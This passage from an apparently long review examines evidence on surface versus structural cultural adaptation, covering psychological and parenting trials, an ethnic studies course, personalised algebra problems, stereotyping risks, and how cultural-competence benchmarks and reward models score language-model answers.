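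The surface version was an Albanian translation, revised after users had commented on the text, pictures and exercises. The deep version added expressions that Albanian speakers use for distress, an exercise that explained the treatment in terms of their own ideas about illness, and a task about how using the app could benefit their family or community. Earlier interviews had suggested that people in this group saw suffering as sent by God or fate (*fati*), to be borne with endurance (*durim*). Heim and colleagues expected the deep version to weaken such beliefs and keep more people using the app.

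| Stage | Surface version | Deep version |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the version | 112 | 110 |
| Completed the opening questionnaires | 47 | 50 |
| Completed the introduction | 24 | 23 |
| Completed session 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Completed session 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Completed the final questionnaires | 9 | 9 |

Only 18 of 222 people answered the final questionnaires, so the researchers did not compare symptoms. They had planned for 320 participants but stopped early when recruitment stalled and funding ran out. The session 3 figures are also too small to be conclusive. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with the deep version losing about five percentage points of its users or gaining about seven.

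More than half of the participants left during the opening questionnaires, before seeing either version, so the adaptation could not have kept them. In each group, about half of those who continued finished the introduction, which contained most of the deep changes. The similar completion rates are weak evidence against a large benefit from those changes.

The two versions of the programme were also fairly similar. They were identical from session 3 onwards, so the deep version had a different opening but much the same treatment. In two earlier trials in Lebanon, dropout was 65% among Lebanese users and 46% among Syrian refugees, but helpers there contacted users every week, whereas in the Albanian trial they only answered questions. Weekly contact with a helper may matter more than either kind of adaptation.

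### What the pooled trials compare

Heim and colleagues cite a better-known effect size of 0.52 in support of adaptation. It comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016), which combined 78 studies with 13,998 participants, 95% of them people of colour. The measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. An effect size of 0.52 means that the average person in the adapted programme does better than about 70% of the other group.

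What the other group received makes a large difference to what the number means:

| Adapted programme compared with | Studies | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 34 | 0.81 | 0.56 to 1.05 |
| Usual care or another active treatment | 25 | 0.60 | 0.32 to 0.89 |
| A different programme with a manual | 10 | 0.45 | 0.01 to 0.90 |
| The same programme, unadapted | 9 | 0.52 | 0.15 to 0.90 |

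Only the last row isolates the effect of adapting, and it rests on nine studies, which range from social skills training for African American children to exposure therapy for East Asian Americans. The interval runs from a slight benefit to a very large one. Hall and colleagues saw signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, which would mean the true effects are smaller than the estimates. They also point out that nobody has shown unadapted treatments to be ineffective for ethnic minorities.

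The nine studies are not divided into surface and deep adaptation, so the figure supports adaptation in general but not one kind over the other. Two other results in the same meta-analysis are relevant, but they conflict. In the American studies, matching clients with therapists of their own ethnicity, a surface change, made no difference (0.63 with matching, 0.65 without, though the therapists in the second group also included people of colour). But programmes built within a culture from the start, which ought to be the most structural, had an average effect of only 0.34, against 0.69 for programmes adapted from elsewhere. Only four programmes were built within a culture, and the interval for their effect ran from −0.42 to 1.10, so this result is no reason to prefer imported programmes. Still, the meta-analysis cannot be cited as evidence that deeper adaptation is better.

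The outcome measures may also hide some benefits. Hall and colleagues note that people of Chinese ancestry may express depression through bodily symptoms, which standard questionnaires capture poorly. If an adapted treatment relieves a patient's headaches and exhaustion, a questionnaire about sadness could miss most of the improvement.

### Deep and surface parenting programmes

van Mourik, Crone and colleagues (2016), in *Parent Training Programs for Ethnic Minorities*, did divide programmes by depth. They combined 18 randomised trials of group courses for parents of children up to 12, most of them from ethnic minorities. Surface changes included translation, group leaders from the parents' own background, and videos showing families like theirs. Deep changes added content, such as sessions on racial socialisation (how parents prepare children for life as members of a racial group) or on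 large groups of siblings.

The effect on parenting was 0.54 for programmes with deep changes, 0.24 for those with only surface changes and 0.10 for those with neither. This is the best evidence in favour of structural adaptation, but the trials did not randomly assign parents to different depths of adaptation. Each trial compared one programme with no programme or with an alternative. The trials also differed in many other ways, including size, so something other than depth may explain some of the difference in effects.

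Size matters because small trials with poor results often go unpublished. Five of the seven deep programmes had trials with 35 or fewer parents per group, compared with three of the nine surface programmes. Simple averages of the published results, without the weighting that a meta-analysis would apply, show how much this changes:

| Size of trial | Deep programmes | Surface programmes |
|---|---|---|
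| 35 or fewer parents per group | 0.76 (5 trials) | 0.21 (3 trials) |
| More than 35 per group | 0.34 (2 trials) | 0.28 (6 trials) |

Nearly all of the advantage is in the small trials. The lower row has only two large trials of deep programmes, so it doesn't refute the advantage, but it is a reason to expect a smaller difference than the one between 0.54 and 0.24.

Two of the small trials come close to directly comparing surface and structural adaptation. Both gave 12 sessions to first-generation Korean American mothers of children aged three to eight, and the same researcher, Kim, led both. The first used Incredible Years, a well-known American course, with surface changes, and had an effect of 0.10. The second used a course that drew on Korean culture, religion and parenting norms, and had an effect of 0.76. But these were different courses in separate trials, and the second trial was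 a pilot. A language model's advice on tantrums could similarly be a translation of the standard advice, or it could start from how the family thinks a parent should behave.

Results outside parenting are less consistent. *Promising Directions*, a review of programmes for people with advanced cancer, found that programmes with both deep and surface changes did better on quality of life than those with surface changes alone, but did no better on any other outcome. *Cultural Adaptations of Healthcare Interventions* (Breckin, Sattar and colleagues, 2026), a guide for health workers, cites a synthesis of mental health programmes for young people in which surface changes left participants no better off than control groups. That synthesis is a book chapter, *Culturally Adapted Preventive Interventions for Children and Adolescents* (2016), whose abstract describes a survey of the most influential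 programmes. A survey of selected programmes can suggest that surface changes are not enough, but it can't estimate how often they fall short.

### Who decides what counts as deep?

All of these comparisons depend on someone sorting programmes into surface and deep, and that sorting is less reliable than the effect sizes make it look. Movsisyan and colleagues found that none of the 35 sets of guidance they reviewed described a specific method for doing it. When two people independently coded half of the parenting trials, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 1.00 on the trials' methods but only 0.55 on the features of adaptation.

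The word "deep" has two nearly opposite uses. Some of the guidance uses "deep structure" to mean a programme's core components, the parts that make it work and that nobody should change. A developer could therefore conclude from one document that the deep structure needs adapting and from another that it must stay as it is. In the savings plan, the arithmetic of saving is a core component in this sense, while the choice between a bank account and a committee is open to change.

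Some changes also belong to more than one category. Hall and colleagues note that Chinese has no term for "assertiveness", a skill that cognitive behavioural therapy often teaches. A translator has to decide what the skill is for and whether the client would want it, so translating the word changes the content as well as the language.

### Where surface changes were enough

Resnicow expected surface changes to make people more willing to accept a message, and sometimes a programme mainly lacks acceptance. *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments* reviewed adapted treatments for depression and found that the changes mostly concerned language, setting and who delivered the therapy, and seldom the content. The treatments still worked well, with an effect of 0.72 in their favour, so the therapy did not need new content to help. Most of that benefit may come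 from the therapy itself, because the treatments were compared with various control conditions and not with unadapted versions.

Among the larger parenting trials, a British programme classed as a surface adaptation had the biggest effect (0.57). Its main change was that local parents led the groups. The "surface" label understates this change, because having a neighbour run the course alters who holds authority in the room, as Gertrude Winston's visiting parents did. A chatbot can't make the same change by giving its narrator a local name, because it isn't a member of the community.

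Online programmes are the interventions most similar to chatbots. *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders*, a review of self-help programmes, found larger effects where developers had adapted more elements, but it included too few studies to determine which elements mattered. Ten surface changes could therefore appear as effective as one structural change. *Cultural adaptation of internet- and mobile-based interventions for mental disorders* (Spanhel, Balci and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 55 articles and found that adapted programmes seemed to work about as well as the originals had for their first audiences. None of the articles compared an adapted programme with the original in the same population.

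### Ethnic studies in San Francisco

In *The Causal Effects of Cultural Relevance* (2017), the economist Thomas Dee and the education researcher Emily Penner studied a ninth-grade ethnic studies course that San Francisco piloted in several high schools. The course changed both the content and the aims of teaching. It covered topics such as stereotypes, racism and social movements, so it addressed Ladson-Billings's third criterion, which most adaptations leave out.

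Several San Francisco schools assigned pupils to the course if their eighth-grade average was below 2.0 (a C). Pupils with averages of 1.9 and 2.1 are much alike, so a sudden difference in their later results probably comes from the course. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. This one was "fuzzy" because some pupils below the cutoff did not take the course and some above it did. Dee and Penner estimated that the course raised attendance by 21 percentage points, grades by 1.4 points on a four-point scale, and credits earned by 23. They called the effects surprisingly large. In a 2021 follow-up with Sade Bonilla, they found that pupils just below the cutoff were also more likely to graduate.

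Richard Sander, a law professor, and Abraham Wyner, a statistician, argued in *Tablet* magazine in 2022 that the data in both studies could not support any conclusion about the course, good or bad. Their doubts deserve weight because this design relies on the few pupils near the cutoff and becomes less reliable when many pupils don't follow the rule. An effect of 1.4 grade points from a single course is also far larger than most school reforms achieve, which is a reason to repeat the study elsewhere before relying on the result.

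Even if the estimates are right, they don't compare structural with surface adaptation. The pupils who missed ethnic studies took other classes, not a version of the same course with a few heroes and holidays added. The result also applies to struggling pupils in a pilot run by committed teachers, and Dee and Penner limit their conclusion to courses taught in supportive conditions. The study makes it plausible that teaching with all three of Ladson-Billings's aims can help pupils greatly, but it is much weaker evidence that a worksheet rewritten by a chatbot can help them.

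### Algebra about what pupils like

Researchers who personalise maths problems, by contrast, change very little, but they can compare the changed problem directly with the original. In a 2013 experiment, the education researcher Candace Walkington randomly assigned 145 ninth-graders to work through one unit of tutoring software with either ordinary algebra story problems or matched problems about their own interests, such as sport, music or films.

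Pupils given personalised problems solved them faster and more accurately than pupils given ordinary ones. The gains were largest in writing an equation from a story and among pupils who had been struggling. When everyone returned to ordinary problems, the personalised group still wrote equations more accurately and efficiently. Changing a problem's topic without changing its mathematics can therefore help pupils learn, which counts in favour of the adaptations that Suchdev and Lovato's models made.

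Walkington's software, however, used what each pupil had said about their interests, while the models had only a country and a language. Walkington and Matthew Bernacki later distinguished three features of personalised learning in a framework. *Depth* is how closely a problem reflects the way a pupil uses numbers when pursuing an interest. *Grain size* is whether the problem fits one pupil or a whole group. *Ownership* is how much of the problem the pupil creates.

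A problem that only mentions cricket is shallow, while one that asks what run rate a team needs from the last six overs is deep, because people who follow cricket already make that calculation. But if the software chose cricket because the pupil is Pakistani, the grain size of its adaptation is an entire nation. The deep problem then serves a pupil who dislikes cricket worse than the shallow one would, because that pupil has to understand run rates before starting on the algebra.

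### When the structure is the stereotype

A serious objection to preferring structural adaptation is that it can assign values to people, even if it avoids the surface details that can stereotype them. A model may base its advice on the assumption that a user from South Asia puts family before self, or that an Albanian regards illness as fate. The user may never notice what the advice leaves out, as with savings advice that offers only Islamic accounts.

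The health studies contain examples of structural adaptation. Breckin and colleagues adapted a British toolkit that helps older people manage their medicines. Older South Asian people told them that relatives often organise the pills and talk to the doctor, so the researchers replaced "you manage your medicines independently" with wording about a responsibility that "you and your family may share", and added prompts for relatives to attend appointments. They attribute the change to South Asian norms of collectivist care.

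This is probably an improvement for many families, but "South Asian" here covers people from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal. A widow in Bradford may have no children nearby, or may not want her son to know what she takes and why. The toolkit's "may" allows for cases like hers, but a chatbot that has learnt the lesson as a rule could address its answer to her son.

Another change concerned patients who hesitate to question a doctor. The researchers treated this hesitation as a preference to respect and softened the wording, but they kept a printed list of questions that families could take along. Without the list, the adaptation could have left some patients with medicines that nobody had explained. Respecting a norm can work against the person who follows it, and Ladson-Billings's third criterion is partly meant for such cases.

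The adaptation in the Albanian trial was based on an assumption of fatalism. Yet 37 of the 145 participants who described their background, about a quarter, were born in Switzerland or Germany. Heim and colleagues suggest that their careful adaptation may have limited the trial's appeal, because their research had found large differences between generations and the app was available only in Albanian. Someone who grew up in Zurich might have preferred German and found an exercise about fate irrelevant.

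Variation within a group can also reverse which treatment works better. *Psychotherapy and Teletherapy in U.S. Latinx Populations* describes a trial with 211 Hispanic and Latino children with anxiety disorders, some of whom received one of two therapies that involved their parents. Children whose parents had adopted less of mainstream American culture did better when the therapy addressed how parents reinforced anxious behaviour, while those whose parents had adopted more did better when it addressed parents' psychological control. A single adaptation for "Latino families" would therefore give some of them the less effective therapy.

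### Assume, stay general or ask

The usual reply is that the objection rules out only adaptation to a fixed picture of a culture. If culture changes and people combine several, as Paris and Ladson-Billings argue, good structural adaptation has to start from the person. Naderbagi, Loblay and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural and Contextual Adaptation of Digital Health Interventions*, make a similar distinction for health apps between cultural competence, which suggests that a developer can finish learning a culture, and cultural humility, which means continuing to learn and to examine one's own assumptions. Van Mourik and colleagues suggest courses flexible enough for parents to fit them to their own values.

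A little arithmetic shows when this matters. Suppose that an assumption about a community is right for a share *p* of its members. Acting on it gives each of them a benefit *b* and does everyone else a harm *h*, compared with a general answer. Assuming is better than staying general only if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*, or *p* > *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*)

If a wrong assumption does three times as much harm as a right one does good, it has to be right for more than 75% of people to do more good than harm overall. The highest figure in the Pakistani surveys is 35%, the share of respondents who saved informally because of religious concerns about banks. At that share, offering the parent in Karachi just Islamic accounts would make sense only if the benefit to an observant family were nearly twice the harm to any other family.

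Asking first keeps the benefit for people who want the change and spares everyone else the harm, but it takes some time and patience, which we can call *c*. Asking is better than assuming when the expected harm of assuming, (1 − *p*) × *h*, is greater than *c*. For a recipe, *c* may be larger, and the model should just answer. For a five-year savings plan or a course of medicine, answering one question is a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent.

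The reply has limits, because it matters who answers the question. Heim and colleagues interviewed members of the community at length and still concluded that they had missed key facts about the people they wanted to reach. Interviews with a group show which values are common in it, but not which ones a particular user holds. The app's opening questionnaires already asked users whether they thought health depended on luck or destiny, so it could have offered the exercise on fate only to those who did.

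A question can also carry a stereotype. "Would you like your family to be involved?" is a fair question for any older patient, but a chatbot that asks it only of patients with South Asian names has already made an assumption about them. Some users won't know which facts matter, so a model needs to know enough about committees and wedding costs to ask about them.

### What users say they want

People disagree on whether a model should adapt to them at all. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Li Lucy, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues (2024) changed names, roles, locations, dialect or writing style in the text given to a system and asked people how it should respond. Some expected the system to behave the same way for every group (*invariance*), while others expected its behaviour to vary (*adaptation*).

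Those who favoured adaptation cited social norms, cultural differences, useful information in the detail itself, and the courtesy of matching the user. Those who favoured invariance thought that adaptation was unnecessary, that systems could not do it properly, or that it would rest on false assumptions. Some also held that there is one correct way to write. Only this last reason is a preference for a single standard. Someone who fears false assumptions could still want a local answer from a model that has checked its assumptions. These results are about expectations and don't show which answers people would act on or benefit from.

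When developers ask about a particular product, people often want something that no list of cultural values would have predicted. Naderbagi and colleagues describe a review of Step-by-Step, the app in the Albanian trial, by young adults and experts in China. The reviewers suggested presenting it as a tool for managing stress or improving academic performance, because a mental health app carried a stigma. This would change the programme's stated purpose without adding surface references such as proverbs or festivals.

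Older people in Bradford and Leeds had more ordinary requests, which differed among Urdu speakers. Breckin and colleagues' advisers asked for Urdu subtitles because some people read Urdu better than they understand it when spoken, while the dubbed videos helped people who could not read it well. Subtitles and dubbing are both surface changes, and either may help someone who cannot follow the instructions on a pill box more than a new account of family responsibility would.

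People do not always use what they praise. Heim and colleagues presented their app at a series of events held by Albanian associations, where people responded with interest and positive feedback. Of the 145 participants who later said how they had heard of the study, only one named an information event.

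## What do current tests of cultural competence reward?

Trials with real users are slow and expensive, so developers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. Benchmarks can also shape models, because developers use the scores to choose between versions. If a benchmark gives marks for naming dishes and festivals, developers may end up with models that name more of them. The fifth prediction was that tests counting cultural details give high scores to token answers.

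### Four kinds of test

Many tests use factual questions, such as the one in CulturalBench about which utensils Chinese people usually use. That question has more than one right answer, but a program can still mark thousands of such answers in seconds.

Other tests compare a model's answers with people's survey responses. The World Values Survey, which researchers often use for this, asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful in dealing with people. A model answering for Japan scores well if its answers match those of Japanese respondents. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) had models rate 150 everyday scenarios and compared their ratings with survey responses. Every model's ratings varied less between societies than people's did. Asking in the local language reduced this shortfall by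 22% to 69%.

In etiquette tests, models judge whether behaviour is acceptable. Social Chemistry 101, a collection based on Reddit posts, includes the rule that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. NormAd covers everyday situations in 75 countries. Such judgements depend heavily on circumstances. Running a blender at 5am may not be rude during Ramadan, for instance, when a whole street may be up before dawn making breakfast.

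The last kind of test scores free text, which is closest to what chatbots do. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask models for "a short text (around 50 words) about a person from China having dinner". No single answer is correct, so the result depends on what the scoring method measures.

### Finding dishes in Wikidata

In Zhao and colleagues' method, GPT-4o-mini lists the foods, drinks, clothes, books, music or forms of transport in each text, depending on the topic. It also labels each item as specific, such as kung pao chicken, or general, such as stir-fry.

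A program then looks up each item in Wikidata, a public database that gives every entry its own number. "Peking duck" has the same number in English and Chinese, so the program can compare languages without translating. If a word has several meanings, such as "lemon", which is both a fruit and a film title, the program follows Wikidata's links between categories until it finds a meaning that fits the topic. It also retrieves the item's country of origin.

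The method calculates four scores from *E*, the set of items that a model produced for one prompt:

- *Granularity* is the share of items that are specific, or (1/|*E*|) Σ *g*(*e*), where *g*(*e*) is 1 for a specific item and 0 for a general one.
- *Diversity* is the number of different items.
- *Culture specificity* is the share of items that Wikidata links to the country in the prompt.
- *Culture consensus* compares the items produced in two languages, *A* and *B*. It is |*Q*ₐ ∩ *Q*ᵦ| / |*Q*ₐ ∪ *Q*ᵦ|, the number of items common to both divided by the number that appear in either.

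Zhao and colleagues tested seven models in 13 languages on 19 countries and regions, with 500 texts per prompt. They report over 85.8 million texts, but their 1,716 prompts would give only about six million across the seven models.

When asked in English about an American reading a favourite book, one model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts. Models named slightly more items on average when the prompt was in the country's own language (26.5 versus 23.6), but there were many exceptions. Naming the country usually increased culture specificity, most of all for English prompts. Consensus was only about 0.2 even for the larger models, so what a model writes about a country depends a good deal on the language of the prompt.

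The extraction step works well, with F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.95 in checks by native speakers of four languages. But 26% to 36% of the extracted items, depending on the topic, had no match in Wikidata, and many of these were books, songs or dishes that do not exist. The models' scores use only matched items, so inventing a Turkish dish apparently doesn't lower a model's score.

### Two dinners in Istanbul

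The two texts below are invented answers to a request for a short text about a person from Turkey having dinner. The first is a token answer:

> After a long day in Istanbul, Elif sits down to dinner. On her table are İskender kebab, hünkârbeğendi, imam bayıldı and kazandibi. She savours every bite. The rich flavours remind her of home, and she feels grateful for good food and a quiet evening.

Meatloaf and apple pie would turn this into a text about an American. It is also an odd weeknight meal for one person, with two heavy meat dishes, a stuffed aubergine and a milk pudding. The second text is structurally adapted:

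> Elif put soup and bread on the table just before seven, but nobody touched them. Her father had not eaten since before dawn. Her brother no longer fasts, but he waited too. When the call to prayer came from the mosque, they all picked up their spoons.

Here the foods could come from almost anywhere, but the Ramadan fast determines when the family eats and raises a small question about what the brother will do.

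The table gives scores only for the foods, on the assumption that Wikidata lists Turkey as the country of origin of the four dishes and that GPT-4o-mini labels soup and bread as general.

| Score | Token text | Structurally adapted text |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | 1 | 0 |
| Diversity | 4 | 2 |
| Culture specificity | 1 | 0 |

The token text does best on all three measures. Measuring consensus requires a version in another language, but a model that named the same four dishes in Turkish would get a perfect score of 1.

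This comparison is a little unfair, because Zhao and colleagues pool 500 texts per prompt rather than grading single answers. Pooling would expose a model that gave Elif the same four dishes every time, since its diversity would stay at 4. The method is therefore useful for testing the second prediction, that the same few details recur. But the repetitive model would still get full marks for granularity and culture specificity, and pooling more texts would not help detect a fast or a family disagreement. Zhao and colleagues say they designed the method for concrete things such as food and music, not for values or moral reasoning.

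The stated justification for the scores is that people describing daily life in their own region tend to give details and mention many culturally specific things. That may be true when they write for strangers, but someone in Istanbul telling a friend about last night's dinner might just say "soup".

### Do people agree with the counts?

Researchers counted cultural items before *MAKIEVAL*. *Translating Across Cultures* (2024) measured the share of culture-specific items that a model edited when adapting a text. *DIWALI* is the best check on this approach because it reports both an item count and ratings by Indian readers.

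Its adaptation score is the share of a model's replacements that appear on a list of 8,817 Indian names, foods, festivals and other items. If a model replaces muffins, Christmas and beer with paratha, Diwali and ginseng, two of the three match and the score is 0.67. The score doesn't measure whether the new item makes sense. In one problem about children unrolling fruit roll-ups, Llama 3.1 8B replaced the sweets with jam-filled parathas. The children still unroll them, and one child's is 24 parathas long, but the replacement would count as successful if "paratha" is on the list.

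Five people from different parts of India rated the cultural relevance of 50 adapted maths problems from each of seven models on a scale from 0 to 5. The table compares their average ratings with the share of exact matches.

| Model | Exact matches | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.855 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.672 | 1.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.635 | 1.98 |
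| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.605 | 2.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.563 | 2.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.479 | 2.53 |

The model with the most exact matches had by far the lowest rating, and the one with the fewest had the second-highest. The rank correlation between exact matches and ratings is about −0.64, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. However, *DIWALI* also reports a looser score for near matches among the remaining replacements, and that score's rank correlation with the ratings is about +0.36. With seven small models, neither figure is reliable, but the counts do not seem to match these readers' judgments.

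The readers' reasons are also unknown. They may have disliked confused writing, which a model with only a billion parameters may produce, more than any lack of cultural depth. The exact-match score also depends on the list used. Llama 2 7B scored 0.855 with the *DIWALI* list and 0.028 with CANDLE, an older collection of cultural facts taken from the web.

Many researchers now have a language model grade the text instead. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the judge model to act as a reader of the target language and rate from 1 to 7 how well a translation adapts culture-specific items. The researchers checked the scores by comparing different judge models, which can show whether the models agree with one another but not whether readers would agree with them.

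In *DIWALI*, two small judge models scored Llama 3.2 1B at 2.7 and 3.2 for cultural relevance, while people scored it at 0.75. Newer judge models can also give much higher scores than people do. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5 among others, judge models gave scores in the 60s to stories that representatives of the Xichangana community in southern Africa had rated 24.5 on average, although those representatives often disagreed with one another.

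### When the score trains the model

During preference training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the chatbot can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with only token cultural references, the chatbot will learn to write them.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on ten cultures by having them pick the best of four answers. Guessing would score 25%, and the best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%.

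They then made small changes to 300 answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. One change altered the central cultural content but kept the label naming the culture. The others removed the label, translated the answer or rephrased it. The best reward models reacted most to the change in content, while weaker ones reacted more to the labels, language and wording. Training a reward model to write out its cultural criteria before judging reduced this reliance on surface features, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the test from 62.6% to 78.8%.

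This is encouraging, but "surface" has a narrower meaning here than in Banks or Resnicow. The 300 answers came from the test's cultural knowledge section, where a dish or a custom may itself be the central content. Zhang and colleagues produced the wrong answers by giving models information about the wrong culture. A reward model can therefore do well by preferring Turkish dishes to Greek ones in a question about Turkey, without being tested on a choice between Elif's four dishes and her family's fast.

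### Six ways to flatten a culture

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, reviewed 20 benchmarks and sorted them by their idea of culture:

- *Knowledge*: facts, traditions and symbols that a model can recall.
- *Preference*: shared values and moral attitudes, usually taken from surveys.
- *Dynamics*: what people do and mean in a particular situation.
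- *Bias*: stereotypes and discrimination in a model's output.

They found that the best-known benchmarks mostly treat culture as knowledge or preference, while anthropologists see it as something people act out, argue over and change. They identified six design choices that reduce culture to fixed traits. The last column shows how many benchmarks their table marks for each choice.

| Design choice | What it leaves out | Benchmarks |
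|---|---|---|
| Taking material from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia | Rural, Indigenous and offline communities | 20 |
| Letting a few annotators represent a group | Differences of class, gender, generation and religion | 16 |
| Reducing moral judgement to a survey scale | People's reasons and circumstances | 7 |
| Treating a country as a culture | Ethnic, religious and linguistic differences within it | 6 |
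| Assuming that a culture agrees | Disputes among its members | 6 |
| Removing the context | History, relationships and power | 4 |

These counts are rough. The table lists 21 entries, not 20, and one of them, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models, not a cultural benchmark. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise the bias test BBQ in the text for lacking context, but do not mark this in the table. They chose the benchmarks by hand and do not claim that the selection represents the field.

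The criticism that benchmarks assume agreement matters most for structural adaptation. Six benchmarks treat the majority vote as the correct answer. For the question of who pays for a wedding in Karachi, a majority vote would give one answer, even though Punjabi and Pashtun families there often do opposite things. A model could score full marks by assuming the majority custom, when the better response is to ask which custom the family follows.

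AlKhamissi and colleagues make six recommendations. Social scientists should help lead each stage of the work, from defining the problem to evaluating the models. Nationality should be one layer of identity among several. Annotators should be able to record doubts, stories and disagreement. Communities should help write the scenarios and decide what counts as a good answer. Benchmarks should map disputes and accept several answers where people really differ. Researchers should combine the four views of culture instead of testing one at a time.

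These changes would make tests fairer, but also slower to build and harder to compare. They might not stop tests from rewarding token answers. Even if residents of Istanbul wrote an excellent scenario about a family dinner, a program could still score the replies by counting the dishes they mention.

### Adapting without stereotyping

*Culture is Not Trivia* explains why a single score for cultural competence is hard to design. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers want systems to be both *adaptive*, giving different answers in different cultural settings, and *discerning*, not adapting when that would be unwelcome or stereotyped. These aims often conflict. For instance, some people want technology to understand their dialect but not to speak it.

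Researchers usually test these aims separately, so the same claim can score well on one test and badly on another. For example, filter coffee is a reasonable answer to a factual question about what people drink in South India, but the reader in *TALES* objected when a story called it a staple of every household there. In 14% of the 57 papers that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, researchers acknowledged that they might have collected stereotypes as cultural knowledge. Other researchers collected stereotypes deliberately so that models could avoid them.

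They argue that the conflict comes from treating culture as a list of facts, when the meaning of a cultural sign depends on who uses it and with whom. In one study they cite, Asian American teenagers used a "foreign" accent both to help their immigrant parents understand them and to mock other pupils. A test question about what this accent means would have no correct answer if it left out who was talking to whom.

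Zhou and colleagues recommend localisation instead. Developers would then need many small tests in place of one general ranking, because a score for one use and audience is weak evidence of performance for another. Zhou and colleagues also suggest studying exchanges in which people enforce or challenge a norm, such as arguments in online comment threads. These would expose a model to disagreement that a list of facts leaves out.

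Their argument also applies to some answer keys. Zhang and colleagues based some of their questions on MANGO, a collection of cultural claims generated by language models. Three people revised the questions, but a reward model may still get marks for matching what earlier models generated about a culture.

### Measuring depth

In 2024, Liu and colleagues borrowed Resnicow's distinction between surface and deep adaptation for their survey of language technology. They classed using a community's language and answering explicit questions about its culture as surface adaptation. A model showed deep adaptation if it made decisions as a member of the culture might, without being asked about culture. They found no work that measured the depth of adaptation.

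Researchers have since begun to test for depth. *DIWALI* checked whether a new festival came with a fitting scenario, but only in a few examples. Bhatt and colleagues masked the cultural markers in stories to see what differences remained, and *JuICE* (2026) tests whether language models can find the passages in long answers that people marked as culturally wrong. None of these gives a depth score that developers could use to compare models. Liu and colleagues' definition may not be the right target for such a score, since a model that always behaves like a typical Pakistani would often be wrong about the Pakistani it is talking to.

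### The case for factual questions

Factual tests have a good defence. In *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025) point out that once a model has recognised the context, a suitable response depends on cultural knowledge. A model that doesn't know about savings committees cannot suggest one or warn about its risks. The text about Elif's family also depends on the fact that the fast ends at sunset.

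Factual questions are easy to mark, and researchers can put the same ones to every model, so they can compare models and repeat the test later. The questions also help show whether a poor answer comes from missing knowledge. Even Zhou and colleagues do not dismiss collections of cultural facts as useless.

The defence fails only when people treat a high score as proof of good adaptation. In *TALES*, models often correctly answered questions about details they had got wrong in their stories. A low score on a factual test is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that lacks the facts can't give correct answers that depend on them.

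### Is the fifth prediction right?

The prediction is largely right for tests that count items, partly because of how they are designed. A program that looks only for named things cannot reward a fitting plot or a better savings plan. *DIWALI* adds some evidence that such counts can differ sharply from readers' judgements.

The prediction does not apply to the other kinds of test. Adding biryani to an answer cannot improve a model's score on a survey question about trust or a factual question about utensils. Survey questions reward agreement with a group's usual answer and factual questions reward recall, both of which have their own drawbacks. Graders that read the whole text could in principle recognise structural adaptation, but so far they have often been too generous.

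The evidence is incomplete even for item counts. The prediction is that people in a community would rank answers differently because they care which one helps them. The readers in *DIWALI* rated only the output of small models, which was mostly surface adaptation, so they had little chance to show whether they would have preferred a structural change.

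## What evidence would separate structural adaptation from added detail?

A test that counts dishes would rank the surface answer about the Karachi wedding above the structural one. Five other tests could do better, though each gives the wrong verdict in some cases:

1. Mask the cultural markers and see whether answers for different communities still differ.
2. Swap the markers of two cultures and see whether the answer stops making sense.
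3. Compare many answers for repetition, and for variety within one culture.
4. Ask members of the community, without telling them who or what wrote the answer, whether it fits their circumstances.
5. Measure whether the answer helped someone do the task.

### Masking and swapping the markers

If a savings plan for Karachi and one for Cleveland are the same once the names, places and currencies have gone, the adaptation was on the surface. Bhatt and colleagues' masking of stories mostly pointed that way. If a difference remains, it also has to be larger than the difference that a trivial rewording would cause. *Repertoires, Not Scores*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes a ratio for this comparison, which *Repertoires, Not Scores* calls persistence:

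persistence = change in a model's preferences across contexts that matter ÷ change across rewordings that don't

Suppose that replacing Cleveland with Karachi changes the recommended way of saving in 30% of answers. If rephrasing the question changes it in 10%, the ratio of the two rates is 3. If rephrasing also changes it in 30%, the ratio is 1, and the model may be reacting to the wording rather than the community.

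Differences in language can also look like differences in culture. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 89,253 outputs about occupations from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. They extracted cultural markers from the stories and news reports among these outputs and trained a classifier to identify which language each marker came from. The classifier was right 99% of the time on the original markers, 72% after translation into English, and 56% when the researchers also masked names, compared with 33% for guessing. Researchers who compare answers in Urdu and English should therefore translate them into one language before masking anything.

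Differences that remain after obvious cues are deleted from a story can come from grammar and have nothing to do with the plot. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues deleted names and gendered words from stories and had a classifier predict whether the main character was female or male. The deletions lowered the classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, from 0.999 to 0.634 for English stories but only from 0.998 to 0.994 for French ones, because French adjectives and other words still agreed with the character's gender.

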